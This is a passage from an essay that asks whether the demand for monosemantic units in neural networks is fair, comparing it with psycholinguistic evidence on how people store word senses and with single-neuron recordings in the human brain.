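The two defining criteria are most awkward for people who rely on the argument from homonymy. These people excuse CHICKEN because its senses are related, but neither criterion mentions relatedness. Someone thinking of the bird may expect it to run away or lay an egg, while someone thinking of the meat may reach for an oven glove. The bird and the meat are therefore different variables with different effects, however closely the senses are connected. By the strict definition, a single human representation for both would fail along with the cat-and-car neuron, and the critics would be right that people fail the test.

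A defender of monosemantic units therefore has to choose between a loose test and a strict one. Most human words pass a loose test that accepts any related contents, but so would a network unit for both birds and their meat, which researchers might well prefer to split. People pass the strict test only if they have a separate symbol for each sense, as Pietroski's theory suggests but Quilty-Dunn's pointers do not.

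The phrase "chosen level of detail" leaves open whether GAME is one thing or several, because the answer depends on what someone wants to explain. Splitting GAME into board games and ball games helps explain why a customer went to a certain shelf in a shop. But "they are playing a game" may be enough to explain why a parent hears shouting in the garden and doesn't worry. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* also leaves the level open, since it calls for each unit to be described at a "chosen granularity". Critics can object that choosing the level decides the count, so a definition that takes the level as given assumes what it should explain.

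Even so, once two researchers agree on what they want to explain, the network determines whether splitting a unit improves the explanation, and either researcher can be wrong about it.

### Concepts as sets of examples

Zhang and colleagues offer a way to compare units with human concepts without first deciding what a meaning is. They treat a human concept as a set of examples, so that the concept of a cat is simply all the cats in the data. A neuron also picks out a set, namely the inputs that activate it, and a combination of neurons picks out the inputs that activate all of them at once. Matching a concept to a network then means comparing two sets. Write *C* for the set of examples of the concept and θ for the set that the chosen neurons pick out. Zhang and colleagues distinguish three increasingly strong kinds of match:

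- **Detection:** θ contains all of *C*, apart from examples with zero probability. It may contain much else, so a neuron that fired for every cat and every car would detect both concepts.
- **Separation:** θ contains all of *C* and nothing else in the data. A neuron for cats and cars separates neither concept.
- **Approximation:** θ also fits *C* across the whole space of possible inputs, including regions where there are no data, with a total error of at most some small number ε. A neuron could separate cats from everything in its training photographs and still fail this test, because it would fire for strange inputs that nobody had shown it.

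The definitions make "reliable detection" precise, but they don't explain why cats and car fronts are two things. The set of inputs that activate a neuron is itself a concept on this approach, and Zhang and colleagues accept that a neuron is polysemantic only relative to the concepts people have. Otsuka (2024), in *What Machine Learning Tells Us About the Mathematical Structure of Concepts*, describes an earlier form of this difficulty, a nineteenth-century objection to the theory that people form concepts by ignoring differences. Someone who ignores the differences between cherries and raw meat ends up with "red juicy food", which hardly seems worth calling a concept. Otsuka notes that formal concept analysis, the mathematical theory that Zhang and colleagues use, avoids such cases by allowing only the groups that the available properties pick out. But for Zhang and colleagues those properties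 are the firings of the neurons, so if a neuron fires for both cats and car fronts, the two together count as a concept.

The approach is more useful for showing why a concept may need several units. Smith and Minda taught people two categories of words coded as six binary digits. Category A consists of six words with at most one 1, plus the exception 111101. Category B consists of six words with at most one 0, plus the exception 000100. A simple neuron fires when a weighted sum of its inputs passes a threshold, so it divides the possible inputs with one flat boundary. No such neuron can separate A from B, because the point halfway between 111101 and 000010, both in A, is also halfway between 111011 and 000100, both in B. That point would have to be on both sides of the boundary, which is impossible.

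Two neurons can do it together:

- Neuron 1 fires if *x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₃ + *x*₄ + 5*x*₅ + *x*₆ < 7. This includes every word in A, and also 000100.
- Neuron 2 fires if *x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₃ − *x*₄ + *x*₅ + *x*₆ > −0.5. This includes all 14 words except 000100.

Only the words in A activate both neurons. A researcher who looked at each neuron separately would find that one is slightly wrong and the other fires for nearly everything, and neither would seem to stand for category A. Zhang and colleagues prove that, for a finite set of examples, combinations of this kind can separate a concept only if no other example lies in the region that the concept's members enclose.

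Results on real data were mixed. Zhang and colleagues trained autoencoders on photographs from ten classes and on restaurant and business reviews with one to five stars, then tested how well neurons matched these 15 concepts. Among neurons of the simple kind, a combination was the best match for 13 of the 15. For the tench, a fish, using five neurons together raised F1 from 0.45 to 0.77 in one autoencoder. In another type of autoencoder, only the most active neurons may fire, and this competition gives each neuron a more complicated boundary. Across both types, the best match for 12 of the 15 concepts was a single neuron of this second type. Whether a concept needs many units therefore depends partly on the type of autoencoder used.

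The most telling test used precisely defined concepts. Zhang and colleagues searched 36 autoencoders trained on the language model Gemma-2-2B for units that matched concepts such as "starts with the letter *b*". For each letter, they took the most selective unit that fired for at least 70% of the right word fragments. Only 5% of these units came close to matching their letter. The unit for *b* also fired for "getBean" and "listBox", and the units in general seemed to track something like "this letter is near the start", a concept that has no word of its own. Starting with a given letter has one precise meaning that people agree on, so vagueness or ambiguity in the human concept cannot explain the mismatch.

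## How many meanings a word has and how the mind stores them

Whether people pass a strict test of single meanings depends partly on how they store words. If a person stores the bird and meat senses of "chicken" in one mental entry, that entry looks like a unit with two meanings. If each sense has its own entry, critics of monosemantic units lose one of their best examples. Psychologists have tested both possibilities, although even counting a word's senses is difficult.

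### Counting senses

*Word Meaning Is Both Categorical and Continuous* (Trott and Bergen, 2023) cites research by Rodd and colleagues that found that about 84% of English words have several related senses, which makes polysemy far more common than homonymy. *Word Meaning* (Rodd, 2026) describes nearly all common words as ambiguous. For example, athletes, rivers, programs and wet paint can all "run", in related but different senses.

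Counts like these rely on dictionaries, which differ. According to *Semantic ambiguity effects on traditional Chinese character naming*, one dictionary has two entries for "bank", with six senses under the financial meaning and six under the sloping mound. The word therefore has two meanings or twelve, depending on whether one counts entries or senses. Oxford University Press publishes its main English dictionary in at least four sizes, and the smaller ones give fewer senses for most words. Sometimes a smaller edition also divides a word's senses differently.

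Trained annotators have the same trouble. Programs that identify a word's sense in a sentence need hand-labelled examples, and Navigli (2009) lists the choice between subtle and broad senses as one reason the task is hard to define. In the 2004 round of Senseval, a competition for such programs, two annotators choosing from the very fine senses in the WordNet database picked the same one about 72% of the time. The OntoNotes project merged fine senses into broader groups and revised the groups until its annotators reached a target of about 90% agreement, so that figure isn't a discovery about English. Merging senses also can't lower agreement, since two people who chose the same fine sense still match after it joins a larger group.

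Linguists' tests for separate senses can give conflicting results. One test is whether a single use of a word can cover two different cases. "I'm painting and Ben is too" sounds odd if one person is painting a portrait and the other stripes on a road, which suggests that "paint" has two senses. But Trott and Bergen also quote a sentence about a portrait painter who tries to get the colour on evenly, as does Jane when she paints stripes on the road. That sentence sounds fine, which suggests one sense.

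Kilgarriff (1992) argued in a doctoral thesis that words do not generally have a finite set of discrete meanings that an ideal dictionary would list. *What is word sense disambiguation good for?* adds that any set of senses is relative to a human purpose.

All this supports the criticism that the demand for monosemantic units is undefined. If the number of senses of "bank" depends on why someone is counting, the number of meanings of a network unit may too. It gives much less support to the charge that the demand is unfair, because a dictionary that lists twelve senses of "bank" doesn't show that anyone has a single mental item with twelve meanings.

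### What an entry might contain

Psychologists call a person's store of words the mental lexicon. *Representation of Different Types of Adjectival Polysemy in the Mental Lexicon* describes three accounts of how the lexicon stores a word's related senses. In the first, each sense has its own entry. In the second, all the senses share one core entry. The third is a hybrid, in which close senses are stored together and distant ones apart.

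A shared entry need not have several meanings, however. Liu distinguishes several versions of the single entry, which have different consequences for critics of monosemantic units:

| Account | What the mind stores for "chicken" | Does a stored item have several meanings? |
|---|---|---|
| Separate entries | One entry for the bird and another for the meat | No |
| One entry with a list | Both senses, listed under one entry | Yes |
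| One entry with a thin core | Whatever the senses have in common, which context then makes specific | No, but its one meaning is vague |
| One entry with a rule | The bird, plus a general rule that animal names can stand for meat | No |
| Hybrid | The two senses together, if they are close enough | Depends on what the shared entry contains |

Only the list clearly supports the critics. A thin core is more like the single broad sense of "cousin". Liu also describes a richer core, a body of information from which the mind can derive every sense of the word. It is harder to say whether that core, or one of Quilty-Dunn's pointers, has one meaning or several.

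### Devitt's case for separate senses

Devitt (2021), in *Semantic polysemy and psycholinguistics*, argues that people usually learn each regular sense of a word separately. A speaker who says "chicken" selects one of its meanings from the lexicon, as with "bank". On the main rival view, the lexicon holds one meaning, and speakers and hearers derive the others from context each time.

One argument for separate senses is that they require no extra mental process. People must already have some way to choose between the two meanings of "bank", and they could use it for "chicken" too. The linguist Robyn Carston replies that people also need a way to derive new meanings, since they understand uses that nobody has taught them. According to Devitt, people are conscious of working out a new use but not of working out a familiar one. The view that they derive familiar uses too therefore requires an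 unconscious version of the process, for which Devitt finds no independent evidence.

Devitt also considers how senses develop. A waiter might say that the ham sandwich is getting impatient, meaning the customer who ordered it. A colleague who hears this for the first time has to work out what it means. If the staff talk like this every day, it would be strange for them to keep working it out instead of learning that the phrase can mean a customer.

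Some psychologists accept that a word has several meanings but think the mind stores them under a single entry. Devitt doubts that this claim has much content. In Devitt's minimal account, an entry is only a disposition to connect a word with a meaning. Someone who connects "chicken" with both the bird and the meat therefore has two dispositions, even if they are causally related.

Under this definition, the account supports monosemantic units less than it first appears to. Two dispositions could depend on the same brain cells, just as a network can treat cats and cars differently even though one neuron responds to both. Devitt's arguments favour separately learned senses, but they don't show that any physical part of the brain has only one meaning.

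Devitt also predicted that experiments would settle little, partly because most of them test listeners. Li and Slevc, whom Devitt quotes, point out that such tests may not be able to distinguish a single representation from separate ones that always become active together.

### Both meanings of "bugs"

The psychologist David Swinney published a well-known example of this difficulty in 1979. People listened to a passage about a man who found spiders, roaches and other bugs in the corner of his room. As they heard "bugs", a string of letters appeared on a screen, and they had to decide whether it was a word. They responded faster to "ant" than to an unrelated word such as "sew". They also responded faster to "spy", even though the passage had made it clear that the bugs were insects and not hidden microphones. When the letters appeared three syllables later, they were faster only for "ant".

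The experiment gives critics an example of a word form with two meanings, which nobody disputes, but not of a concept with two meanings. A critic could compare "bugs" with a polysemantic neuron, since the word briefly activates both meanings whatever the context. But the result would be the same if "bugs" had two entries with the same sound, because the sound would activate both. The later test also suggests that people soon continue with only one meaning.

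### Wrapping paper and the daily paper

Klein and Murphy (2001) tested whether using a word in one sense makes a related sense easier to understand. *The Mental Representation of Polysemy across Word Classes* describes a version in which people read two phrases in succession and judged as quickly as possible whether each made sense. The phrases shared a word, used either in the same sense, as in "wrapping paper" and "shredded paper", or in different senses, as in "shredded paper" and "daily paper". People were more likely to accept the second phrase, and tended to do so faster, when the sense stayed the same.

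Trott and Bergen report that people were also less accurate when the sense changed than when the first phrase was neutral, with a blank in front of "paper", so the earlier sense seemed to interfere. In a separate memory test, people who had seen "wrapping paper" were worse at recognising the word "paper" in "liberal paper" than in "shredded paper".

Klein and Murphy concluded that people store the senses of a word like "paper" separately, with little overlap. If so, "paper", like "bank", is not a single mental item with several meanings, and the objection from human concepts loses much of its support.

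However, Trott and Bergen describe two other explanations. People might store one core meaning and need extra time to apply a different rule to it. Or they might have no separate senses at all, and "shredded paper" might be easier after "wrapping paper" only because people use the two phrases in more similar contexts. The results could also depend on the words tested, since "paper" meaning a sheet and "paper" meaning a newspaper with political opinions are not very close in meaning. Liu takes Klein and Murphy's work as evidence about distantly related senses, which may behave like homonyms even if closer ones do not.

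### When senses help and when they compete

Other experiments found a clear difference between polysemous words and homonyms. Klepousniotou and Baum, in *Disambiguating the Ambiguity Advantage Effect in Word Recognition*, found an advantage in recognising polysemous words but not homonyms. This fits the contrast between "twist" and "bark" that Rodd and colleagues reported in 2000. *What is semantic diversity and why does it facilitate visual word recognition?* found the same contrast in two large databases of response times, although the effects were only narrowly statistically significant.

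The usual explanation is that the unrelated meanings of "bark" have separate entries that compete, while the senses of "twist" share an entry. But the difference could also arise without entries, because unrelated meanings are further apart. Klepousniotou, Titone and Romero (2008), in *Making sense of word senses*, tested whether closeness matters, using Klein and Murphy's method with phrases such as "tasty chicken". They found that comprehension depended on how much a word's senses overlapped, which may be why earlier researchers disagreed about whether polysemous words behave like homonyms.

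Brain activity also differs between the two kinds of word. *Metaphor Is Between Metonymy and Homonymy* describes an experiment that recorded the M350, a magnetic signal from the brain, while people read pairs of phrases. In the left hemisphere, the signal for "liberal paper" came earlier after "lined paper" than after an unrelated phrase, "military forces". For "savings bank", it came later after "river bank" than after the unrelated "salty dish". The experimenters concluded that the senses of "paper" share an entry and the meanings of "bank" do not.

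In some participants, the signal for polysemous words also came later in the right hemisphere, which the experimenters took as a sign of competition between senses within one entry. Of these results, this one comes closest to showing what critics need, a single entry that lists several senses. But if the senses are distinct enough to compete, a defender can still give the reply that Pietroski's theory allows and compare network units with the senses rather than with the entry.

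Readers' eye movements suggest another account, in which a word's meaning can stay open at first. *Processing and Representation of Ambiguous Words in Chinese Reading* describes work by Frazier and Rayner in which people read sentences that made a word's intended meaning clear only later. If the word was a homonym and the sentence turned out to need its less common meaning, readers spent longer on the part that revealed this, apparently because they had chosen the wrong meaning and had to go back for the other one. Polysemous words caused no such delay. Frazier and Rayner inferred that readers first activate an unspecific core meaning and fill in the sense when they need it.

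If they are right, people can understand part of a sentence without choosing a sense, which fits Quilty-Dunn's claim that a thought can contain an unresolved ambiguity. But an unspecific core meaning is not a list of meanings. Foraker and Murphy also later found signs of separate senses with a similar method, so the evidence is divided.

### Speakers avoid "chicken" but not "glass"

Studying speakers may reveal more than studying listeners, because a speaker already knows which meaning is intended. Rabagliati and Snedeker (2013), in *The Truth About Chickens and Bats*, had people describe pictures when a bare name could fit more than one of them. Speakers avoided calling either one just "chicken" when a live chicken and chicken as food were both present, but they often said just "glass" even when both a sheet of glass and a drinking glass were present.

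The experiment assumes that people plan what they mean before they choose the sound of a word. If two things fall under one meaning, a speaker can notice while planning that the meaning doesn't distinguish them. A speaker may not notice the ambiguity before speaking if the things have separate meanings that happen to share a sound. Rabagliati and Snedeker therefore concluded that the two uses of "chicken" share a meaning, while people store the two senses of "glass" separately.

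They attribute the difference to regularity. English uses many animals' names for their meat, so a person can derive one sense of "chicken" from the other. No similar pattern predicts that "glass" will name both a drinking vessel and a window pane, so people have to memorise that it does.

This result gives the objection mixed support. People seem to store separate items for the senses of the polysemous word "glass", so that word doesn't support the objection. "Chicken" may support it, because something in the speaker's mind covers both the bird and the food. But if this is a shared meaning, it is one broad meaning rather than two. The speakers might also have been thinking of the animal in both cases, since anyone who sees a roast chicken knows where it came from. The experiment can show that people connect the two uses without showing that one stored item means both.

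### Friendly lamb and marinated lamb

The experiments so far share a weakness. Two uses of a word usually occur in more similar contexts when they have the same sense than when they have different senses, so an apparent difference between senses could be a difference between contexts.

Some psychologists think each use of a word takes the mind to a slightly different place in a continuous space of meanings, a view Trott and Bergen call pure exemplar theory. "The boy runs" and "the cheetah runs" are close together, and "the clock runs" is further away. On this view, a sense is only a convenient name for a cluster of uses. This would support critics of monosemantic units, since nothing in the mind would mark where one meaning stopped and the next began.

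Trott and Bergen propose a hybrid that has both a continuous space and real senses. The senses distort the space, so that uses on the same side of a sense boundary move closer together and uses on opposite sides move apart. If *x* is the original distance between two uses, one version of the theory makes the new distance:

- *x* / β₁ if the uses have the same sense
- *x* + (1 − *x*) / β₂ if they have different senses

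The constants β₁ and β₂ set the strength of the effect. If β₁ is 2, β₂ is 4 and the original distance is 0.4, the distance falls to 0.2 for two uses with the same sense and rises to 0.4 + 0.6/4 = 0.55 for two uses with different senses.

To measure *x*, Trott and Bergen used BERT, a language model that turns each occurrence of a word into a list of numbers that depends on the rest of the sentence. For two such lists **u** and **v**, they calculated the cosine distance:

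distance = 1 − (**u** · **v**) / (|**u**| |**v**|)

Two experiments then tested 104 words. Dictionaries treat 30 of them as homonyms and 74 as polysemous. Each word appeared in four sentences, two for each meaning. People read one sentence, such as "They liked the marinated lamb", and then another, such as "They liked the friendly lamb", and pressed a key to show whether each made sense. Nonsense sentences were mixed in so that the answer was not always yes. The first experiment had 180 participants after exclusions, and the second had 187.

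The theories make different predictions, so the results could rule some of them out:

| Theory | Does distance matter? | Does a sense boundary matter? | Does the boundary matter more for homonyms? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate entries for all senses | No | Yes | No |
| One core entry for related senses | No | Yes | Yes |
| Continuous space without senses | Yes | No | No |
| Hybrid | Yes | Yes | No |
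| Hybrid in which homonyms are a special case | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Result** | **Yes, for speed** | **Yes** | **No difference found** |

In the first experiment, when the sense stayed the same, people answered correctly 89.3% of the time, and their correct answers took 1,068 milliseconds on average. When the sense changed, accuracy fell to 79.9% and correct answers took 1,159 milliseconds. A change of sense made people slower and less accurate even after Trott and Bergen controlled for distance, which counts against the view that word meanings form a space without separate senses. Greater distance also made people slower after Trott and Bergen controlled for sense boundaries, which counts against the view that the mental lexicon works like a dictionary. The second experiment showed the same pattern.

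Distance mattered even between two uses with the same sense. "Lamb" means the meat in both "roasted lamb" and "marinated lamb", but the mind apparently doesn't treat the two uses as identical in meaning. In this theory, a sense is a region that includes some variation in meaning.

If the hybrid theory is right, people treat some differences in meaning as boundaries, so critics can't claim that word meanings simply blur into one another. But once distance was taken into account, a sense boundary had no detectably larger effect for homonyms than for polysemous words. People may therefore keep the animal and meat senses of "lamb" apart in much the same way as the two meanings of "bank". If they do, defenders of a network unit that responds to both the animal and the meat can't cite a human precedent for it.

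Trott and Bergen's failure to find a difference between homonyms and polysemous words doesn't prove that there is none, especially since they tested only 30 homonyms. They also dropped eight words because people had rated uses that supposedly shared a sense as barely related, so the dictionary's boundaries fit people's judgements fairly well for the remaining words. BERT was trained only on text, and if it measures some distances badly, a sense boundary may seem important only because it makes up for BERT's errors.

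An experiment with an invented word could avoid this last problem. Everyone would learn the word from the same sentences, but only half the participants would also learn that it has two senses. If the hybrid theory is right, those who learned about the senses should find it harder to switch between them. If there are only distances, both groups should find it equally hard. Varying the contexts within each sense would also test the dictionary-like theories, since they predict that such differences have no effect.

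### Where the evidence points

Haber and Poesio (2024), in *Polysemy—Evidence from Linguistics, Behavioral Science, and Contextualized Language Models*, review this literature and find support for various hybrid models. They report that the senses of polysemous words range from nearly identical to almost as unrelated as the meanings of a homonym. They also warn that loose definitions and selective choices of which words to study limit what the traditional analyses can show.

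Liu's review gives more weight to a shared representation. The senses of a polysemous word often make one another easier to understand, while the meanings of a homonym interfere with one another. Distant senses are the exception, many of which come from metaphor, as when both a person and a bank card "expire". The philosopher Agustín Vicente defends a single representation even for these.

*Offline dominance and zeugmatic similarity normings of variably ambiguous words* notes that most experiments favour an unspecific meaning for polysemous words and only a few favour separate senses. It also finds that people don't treat all polysemous words alike. If the experiments used different kinds of words, the majority result is weak evidence about polysemous words in general, since "chicken" and "glass" may both be polysemous but stored differently.

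An alternative to counting a word's senses is to measure how its meaning varies. Bruera, Zamani and Poesio (2024), in *Polysemy through the lens of psycholinguistic variables*, asked 25 volunteers to rate nouns in 100 short phrases for concreteness and for their links to sight, hearing, touch, smell and taste. For example, the book in "open the book" is more concrete than the one in "explain the book". The average ratings were very reliable (0.945 out of 1), but this implies a reliability of only about 0.41 for a single rater. The ratings describe the difference between the two uses of "book" without anyone having to decide whether the word has two senses. But they can't show that one sense changes gradually into another, because the researchers chose phrases that were clearly concrete or clearly abstract.

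The evidence now favours some kind of hybrid, but the two kinds have different consequences for the objection. One keeps close senses in a shared entry and distant senses in separate ones. Trott and Bergen's version gives each sense its own region of a continuous space, however close the senses are. Researchers could test between them by repeating the sentence task with regular pairs, such as the two kinds of lamb, and irregular pairs, such as the two kinds of glass, matched for distance. If a change of sense slows people only for "glass", they probably have a shared entry for "lamb", though critics would still have to show that this entry contains two meanings and not one broad one. If it slows people for both, they separate even the senses that critics have the best reason to think they combine.

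## Whether single neurons in the human brain carry one meaning

Reaction times are only indirect evidence of how the mind stores meanings, but neuroscientists can examine a brain cell directly. A brain cell is the closest human match to a neuron in a network, since both are single parts of a larger system and their activity varies with the system's input. If human brain cells each had one meaning, it would be hard to call the demand for monosemantic units unrealistic. One group of studies suggests that some cells come close to having one meaning, while another finds cells much like the network neuron that responds to both cats and cars.

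### Recording from one cell

Researchers can't ethically implant electrodes in a healthy person's brain, so nearly all the evidence on single human neurons comes from people who need brain surgery anyway. When drugs fail to control a patient's epilepsy, surgeons may remove the tissue where the seizures start. To find it, they implant electrodes and leave them in for seven to ten days. They choose the sites on medical grounds alone, often in the medial temporal lobe, a region deep in the side of the brain that includes the hippocampus and is essential for forming new memories.

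The electrodes can carry much finer wires at their tips. *Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses* (Rey, Panagiotaropoulos and colleagues, 2025) describes recordings from electrodes that each ended in eight recording wires and a ninth for reference. A neuron signals with brief electrical pulses called spikes, and a wire picks up spikes from any neuron close to it. Software then sorts the spikes by shape, since spikes from the same neuron look alike. Sometimes it can't separate the spikes of nearby neurons, and researchers call the combined signal a multi-unit. Of the 737 signals that Rey and colleagues recorded, 353 were multi-units.

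Neighbouring neurons in the region usually respond to unrelated things, so if the software fails to separate two cells that each have one meaning, they can look like one polysemantic cell.

The patients are only available for a few days, so researchers usually begin with a screening session. Rey and colleagues showed over 100 pictures 15 times each, mostly of celebrities, landmarks and the patient's friends and relatives, because familiar things are most likely to make these neurons respond. They then based the main experiment on pictures that had produced responses.

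### The Jennifer Aniston neuron

Concept cells are neurons in the medial temporal lobe that fire for one person, place or thing however it appears. The most famous one responded to photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston. In *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory*, Arruda and Quian Quiroga (2026) explain that such cells can also respond to a person's written and spoken name, so they can't be responding only to a face. Some even respond to a pronoun that refers to the person.

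*An extension of the localist representation theory* quotes a report of a neuron that fired for three pictures of the television host Oprah Winfrey and for her name, written and spoken. Another fired for the actress Halle Berry even when she was masked as Catwoman. Some cells also seem to respond to a meaning across languages. *Shared neural geometries for bilingual semantic representations* reports correlated responses to "tierra" and "earth" in neurons of bilingual people.

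According to *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe*, concept cells respond on average to only 1–3% of the pictures that patients see. One neuron produced 45% of all its spikes in response to a picture of Stonehenge. Researchers could tell from the cells' activity which person a patient was looking at, but generally not which photograph of that person.

Rodrigo Quian Quiroga, who led the discovery of the Aniston neuron, thinks that a small group of concept cells represents each person or thing, and that a cell can belong to several groups. He does not think concept cells are grandmother cells, the name neuroscientists give to hypothetical cells that would each be the brain's only cell for one thing a person knows.

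A screening session also can't show that a cell responds to only one thing. Suppose a patient can recognise 20,000 things, and each cell of a certain kind responds to a random 1% of them, or 200. If the patient sees 100 pictures, such a cell will respond to one of them on average. Of the cells that respond to any picture, about 58% will respond to exactly one. These cells will look monosemantic, though each also responds to 199 things the patient wasn't shown.

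### One person in two stories

Rey and colleagues tested whether a cell's response to a person depends on the situation. They wrote four short stories for each session, two about each of two people (or, in five sessions, two places). In one story, the narrator visits the Iguazu waterfalls at Christmas and runs into the actor Jackie Chan, who compliments his shirt. Nine patients learned the stories from pictures and narration, then told them from memory, and repeated this 10 to 15 times.

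One neuron normally fired about 5 times a second, but it fired about 25 times a second when the Argentinian television host Diego Topa appeared, whichever story he was in. While patients were learning the stories, 33 units responded more to one of the two people or places, and 32 of them (97%) showed no significant difference between the two stories about that person or place. A program that used all the recorded cells identified the person 84% of the time but did no better than chance at identifying the story.

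During recall, none of the 22 units that the team could test distinguished between the stories. Six of these are weak evidence because they no longer responded significantly more to one person than to the other. A cell that isn't clearly responding to Diego Topa would probably not respond differently to two stories about him. The other 16 are stronger evidence, especially since the patients were not looking at his picture when they spoke. While learning, they had seen the same picture in both stories, which could have made the responses more alike.

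*Distinct neuronal populations in the human brain combine content and context* (Bausch, Niediek and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar conclusion with a larger sample. The researchers recorded 3,109 neurons from 16 patients, who compared pictures according to different questions. They found 597 neurons that responded to particular pictures and 200 that responded to the context (the question), but only 50 that represented a specific combination of picture and question. People apparently remember an item in its context mostly by using separate neurons for the item and the context.

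In an earlier experiment, however, some concept cells fired for a picture of something else when the patient had to compare it with the cell's preferred concept. The patient may have been thinking of the preferred concept. If so, the cell still had one meaning, but anyone who judged its meaning only by the picture shown would have counted two.

Stable responses are good evidence that a cell reliably detects something, which is one test for a monosemantic unit, but much weaker evidence that it detects only one thing. Each session compared two people or places, so if the Diego Topa cell also fired for lighthouses, the experiment would not have shown it.

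### Airplanes and Leslie Nielsen

Concept cells often respond to more than one thing. The "Jennifer Aniston" label is misleading. Arruda and Quian Quiroga report that a neuron that fired for Aniston also fired for Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in the television series *Friends*, but not for the rest of the cast. Another neuron responded to two actors from the *Rocky* films, Mr. T and Dolph Lundgren, but not to the star, Sylvester Stallone.

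De Falco, Ison and colleagues (2016), in *Long-term coding of personal and universal associations underlying the memory web*, investigated whether these combinations are coincidences. They showed 49 patients about 100 pictures of familiar people and places per session. Of the 260 single neurons that responded to any picture, 129 responded to more than one, so about half of the neurons with any known meaning seemed to have at least two.

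The researchers needed a measure of relatedness that didn't depend on their own ingenuity. Twelve patients rated how closely 10 to 15 of the pictures were related. For the whole sample, the team counted web pages that mentioned two names together and compared that with how often each name appeared alone. For each cell, they then calculated two averages:

- the association between pairs of pictures that both made the cell respond
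- the association between pairs in which only one picture did

One neuron responded to three of a patient's relatives and two celebrities. The patient's own ratings of how closely people were associated averaged 0.89 for pairs the neuron responded to and 0.12 for comparison pairs. Across the single neurons, association was significantly higher for the pairs a neuron responded to, whether measured by patients' ratings or by web counts. Neither visual resemblance nor broad categories explained this. When a cell responded to two actors, for example, they tended to be more closely connected than actors usually are.

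De Falco and colleagues doubt that the cell had one meaning and responded to the second picture only because it reminded the patient of the first. Their reason is that the cells responded after about 253 milliseconds on average, whereas cells in an earlier experiment took about 409 milliseconds when a cue made patients recall a picture.

De Falco and colleagues conclude that when a neuron responds to several things, those things are typically related, but their figures suggest a weaker link. A cell that responded to one picture had about a 4% chance of responding to another that was closely associated with it, and about a 1% chance if the association was weak. Suppose 5 of the other 99 pictures are closely associated with the first. The expected number of extra responses is 5 × 0.04 = 0.2 to those pictures and 94 × 0.01 = 0.94 to the rest. Most of the extra responses would be to things with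 no obvious connection, because there are so many more of them. Some of those things may have a private connection for the patient that web counts miss. Even so, the fourfold difference in probability shows only that association makes a response more likely.

One example of a related pair is a hippocampal neuron that responded to pictures of the inside and outside of an airplane and to Leslie Nielsen, who starred in the comedy *Airplane!* (1980). Someone who didn't know the film would group this neuron with the one for cats and car fronts, but someone familiar with it might say that the neuron has a single meaning, the film, or two meanings connected by the film.

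On the second reading, the neuron resembles a polysemous word more than a polysemantic unit, because its meanings are related. The resemblance is inexact because the senses of "chicken" are connected for every English speaker, while the connection between airplanes and Nielsen depends on what a person has watched. The neuron would also fail a strict test that requires a unit to match a single causal variable, since people expect an airplane, but not Nielsen, to take off.

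Explaining a cell after the fact also carries some risk. Arruda and Quian Quiroga think this one probably reflects the patient's experience, but they infer that experience from the responses.

### Forty-seven minutes of podcasts

Most of the evidence for concept cells comes from experiments with pictures, but people seldom experience the world as a series of unconnected pictures. Melissa Franch, Benjamin Hayden and colleagues at Baylor College of Medicine recorded hippocampal neurons while patients listened to stories. They found that individual neurons responded to words from several unrelated categories, and that many neurons together represented the meaning of a word. *The neural code for semantics during language comprehension*, the abstract of a talk about this work, reports that words with more than one meaning, such as "bank", evoked a wider range of responses.

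Yan and Hayden (2026) extend the comparison with AI in *Polysemanticity in Human Hippocampal Neurons*, an account of their team's May 2026 preprint. They apply the term "polysemantic", borrowed from research on networks, to the brain. The team recorded 498 neurons while fifteen patients listened to six podcasts totaling 7,346 words.

The team first represented each noun with numbers from the language model GPT-2. It then fitted a weighted sum of those numbers to each neuron's firing, so that it could predict how the neuron would respond to any noun. When the researchers applied this to 50,000 nouns, the neurons they show had several separate peaks, each in a different region of meaning. An ideal concept cell would have one narrow peak. (The patients can't have heard more than 7,346 of the 50,000 nouns, so most of each map is extrapolation.)

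The researchers also took the nouns for which each neuron fired most and measured how far apart they were in meaning. These nouns tended to be farther apart than nouns chosen at random, whether the researchers used the top 10 or the top 100. In a separate analysis, they looked for response patterns shared by groups of neurons and found 13. One pattern favoured words with similar meanings, eight were no different from chance, and four favoured words that were unusually far apart in meaning.

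If the finding is right, it is the best human parallel yet to the artificial neuron that responds to both cats and cars. Yan and Hayden attribute it to superposition, arguing that one neuron can safely represent several very different topics because they seldom come up at once. But brains may also have polysemantic neurons without superposition, as artificial networks can.

The neurons' preferences also changed from one story to the next in all 15 patients. Rey and colleagues found cells whose responses did not depend on the story, but they compared responses to one familiar person in two stories, while Yan and Hayden compared a neuron's whole pattern of preferences across nouns. This difference may explain why the findings seem to conflict.

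### Cells that respond to combinations

A neuron can respond to several things without storing unrelated meanings. A neuron with mixed selectivity responds to a combination of task features, such as which picture is on the screen and what the subject has to do with it. Mattia Rigotti and colleagues (2013) found such neurons in the prefrontal cortex of monkeys that were remembering sequences of pictures, and argued that mixed selectivity makes the brain more flexible.

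A small example shows why. Suppose a monkey should press a lever for picture A in the first task and for picture B in the second, but not otherwise. Let *p* be 1 for picture A and 0 for picture B, and let *q* be 0 in the first task and 1 in the second. The monkey should press when exactly one of *p* and *q* is 1. No cell that adds up *p* and *q* and fires above a threshold can do this, whatever weights it uses. With a third cell that fires only when both are 1, the problem becomes easy:

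press = *p* + *q* − 2*pq*

The cell for *pq* has a definite role, even though the picture and the task it responds to have nothing in common. An experimenter who showed the monkey only pictures, or varied only the task, would misdescribe that role.

Yan and Hayden found similar results when they compared three ways to predict a neuron's firing: from the word alone, from the word plus the preceding words, and from both while allowing the preceding words to change how the neuron responded to the word. The third predicted firing best for nearly every length of context they tried. About a quarter of the neurons seemed unresponsive until the researchers allowed for this effect of context.

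This gives critics of monosemantic units a better argument than the observation that cells respond to many things. If the brain needs cells for combinations, some of the mixed responses are useful, and a researcher who split every unit into simple concepts would lose track of what the unit did. But a unit for a combination can still have a single causal role, so the cell for *pq* is not evidence that the brain tolerates cells like the one for cats and cars.

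### "Sun" and "son"

Jamali, Grannan and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic encoding during language comprehension at single-cell resolution*, recorded from the left prefrontal cortex, near the front of the brain, while patients listened to sentences. The patients were awake and about to receive implants for deep brain stimulation, and the researchers recorded briefly before the clinical recordings began.

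The researchers sorted the words into nine categories, such as food, animals, actions and names. Of 133 neurons in the main sample, 19 distinguished at least one category from the rest. Sixteen of those responded to just one category, and the other three responded to two.

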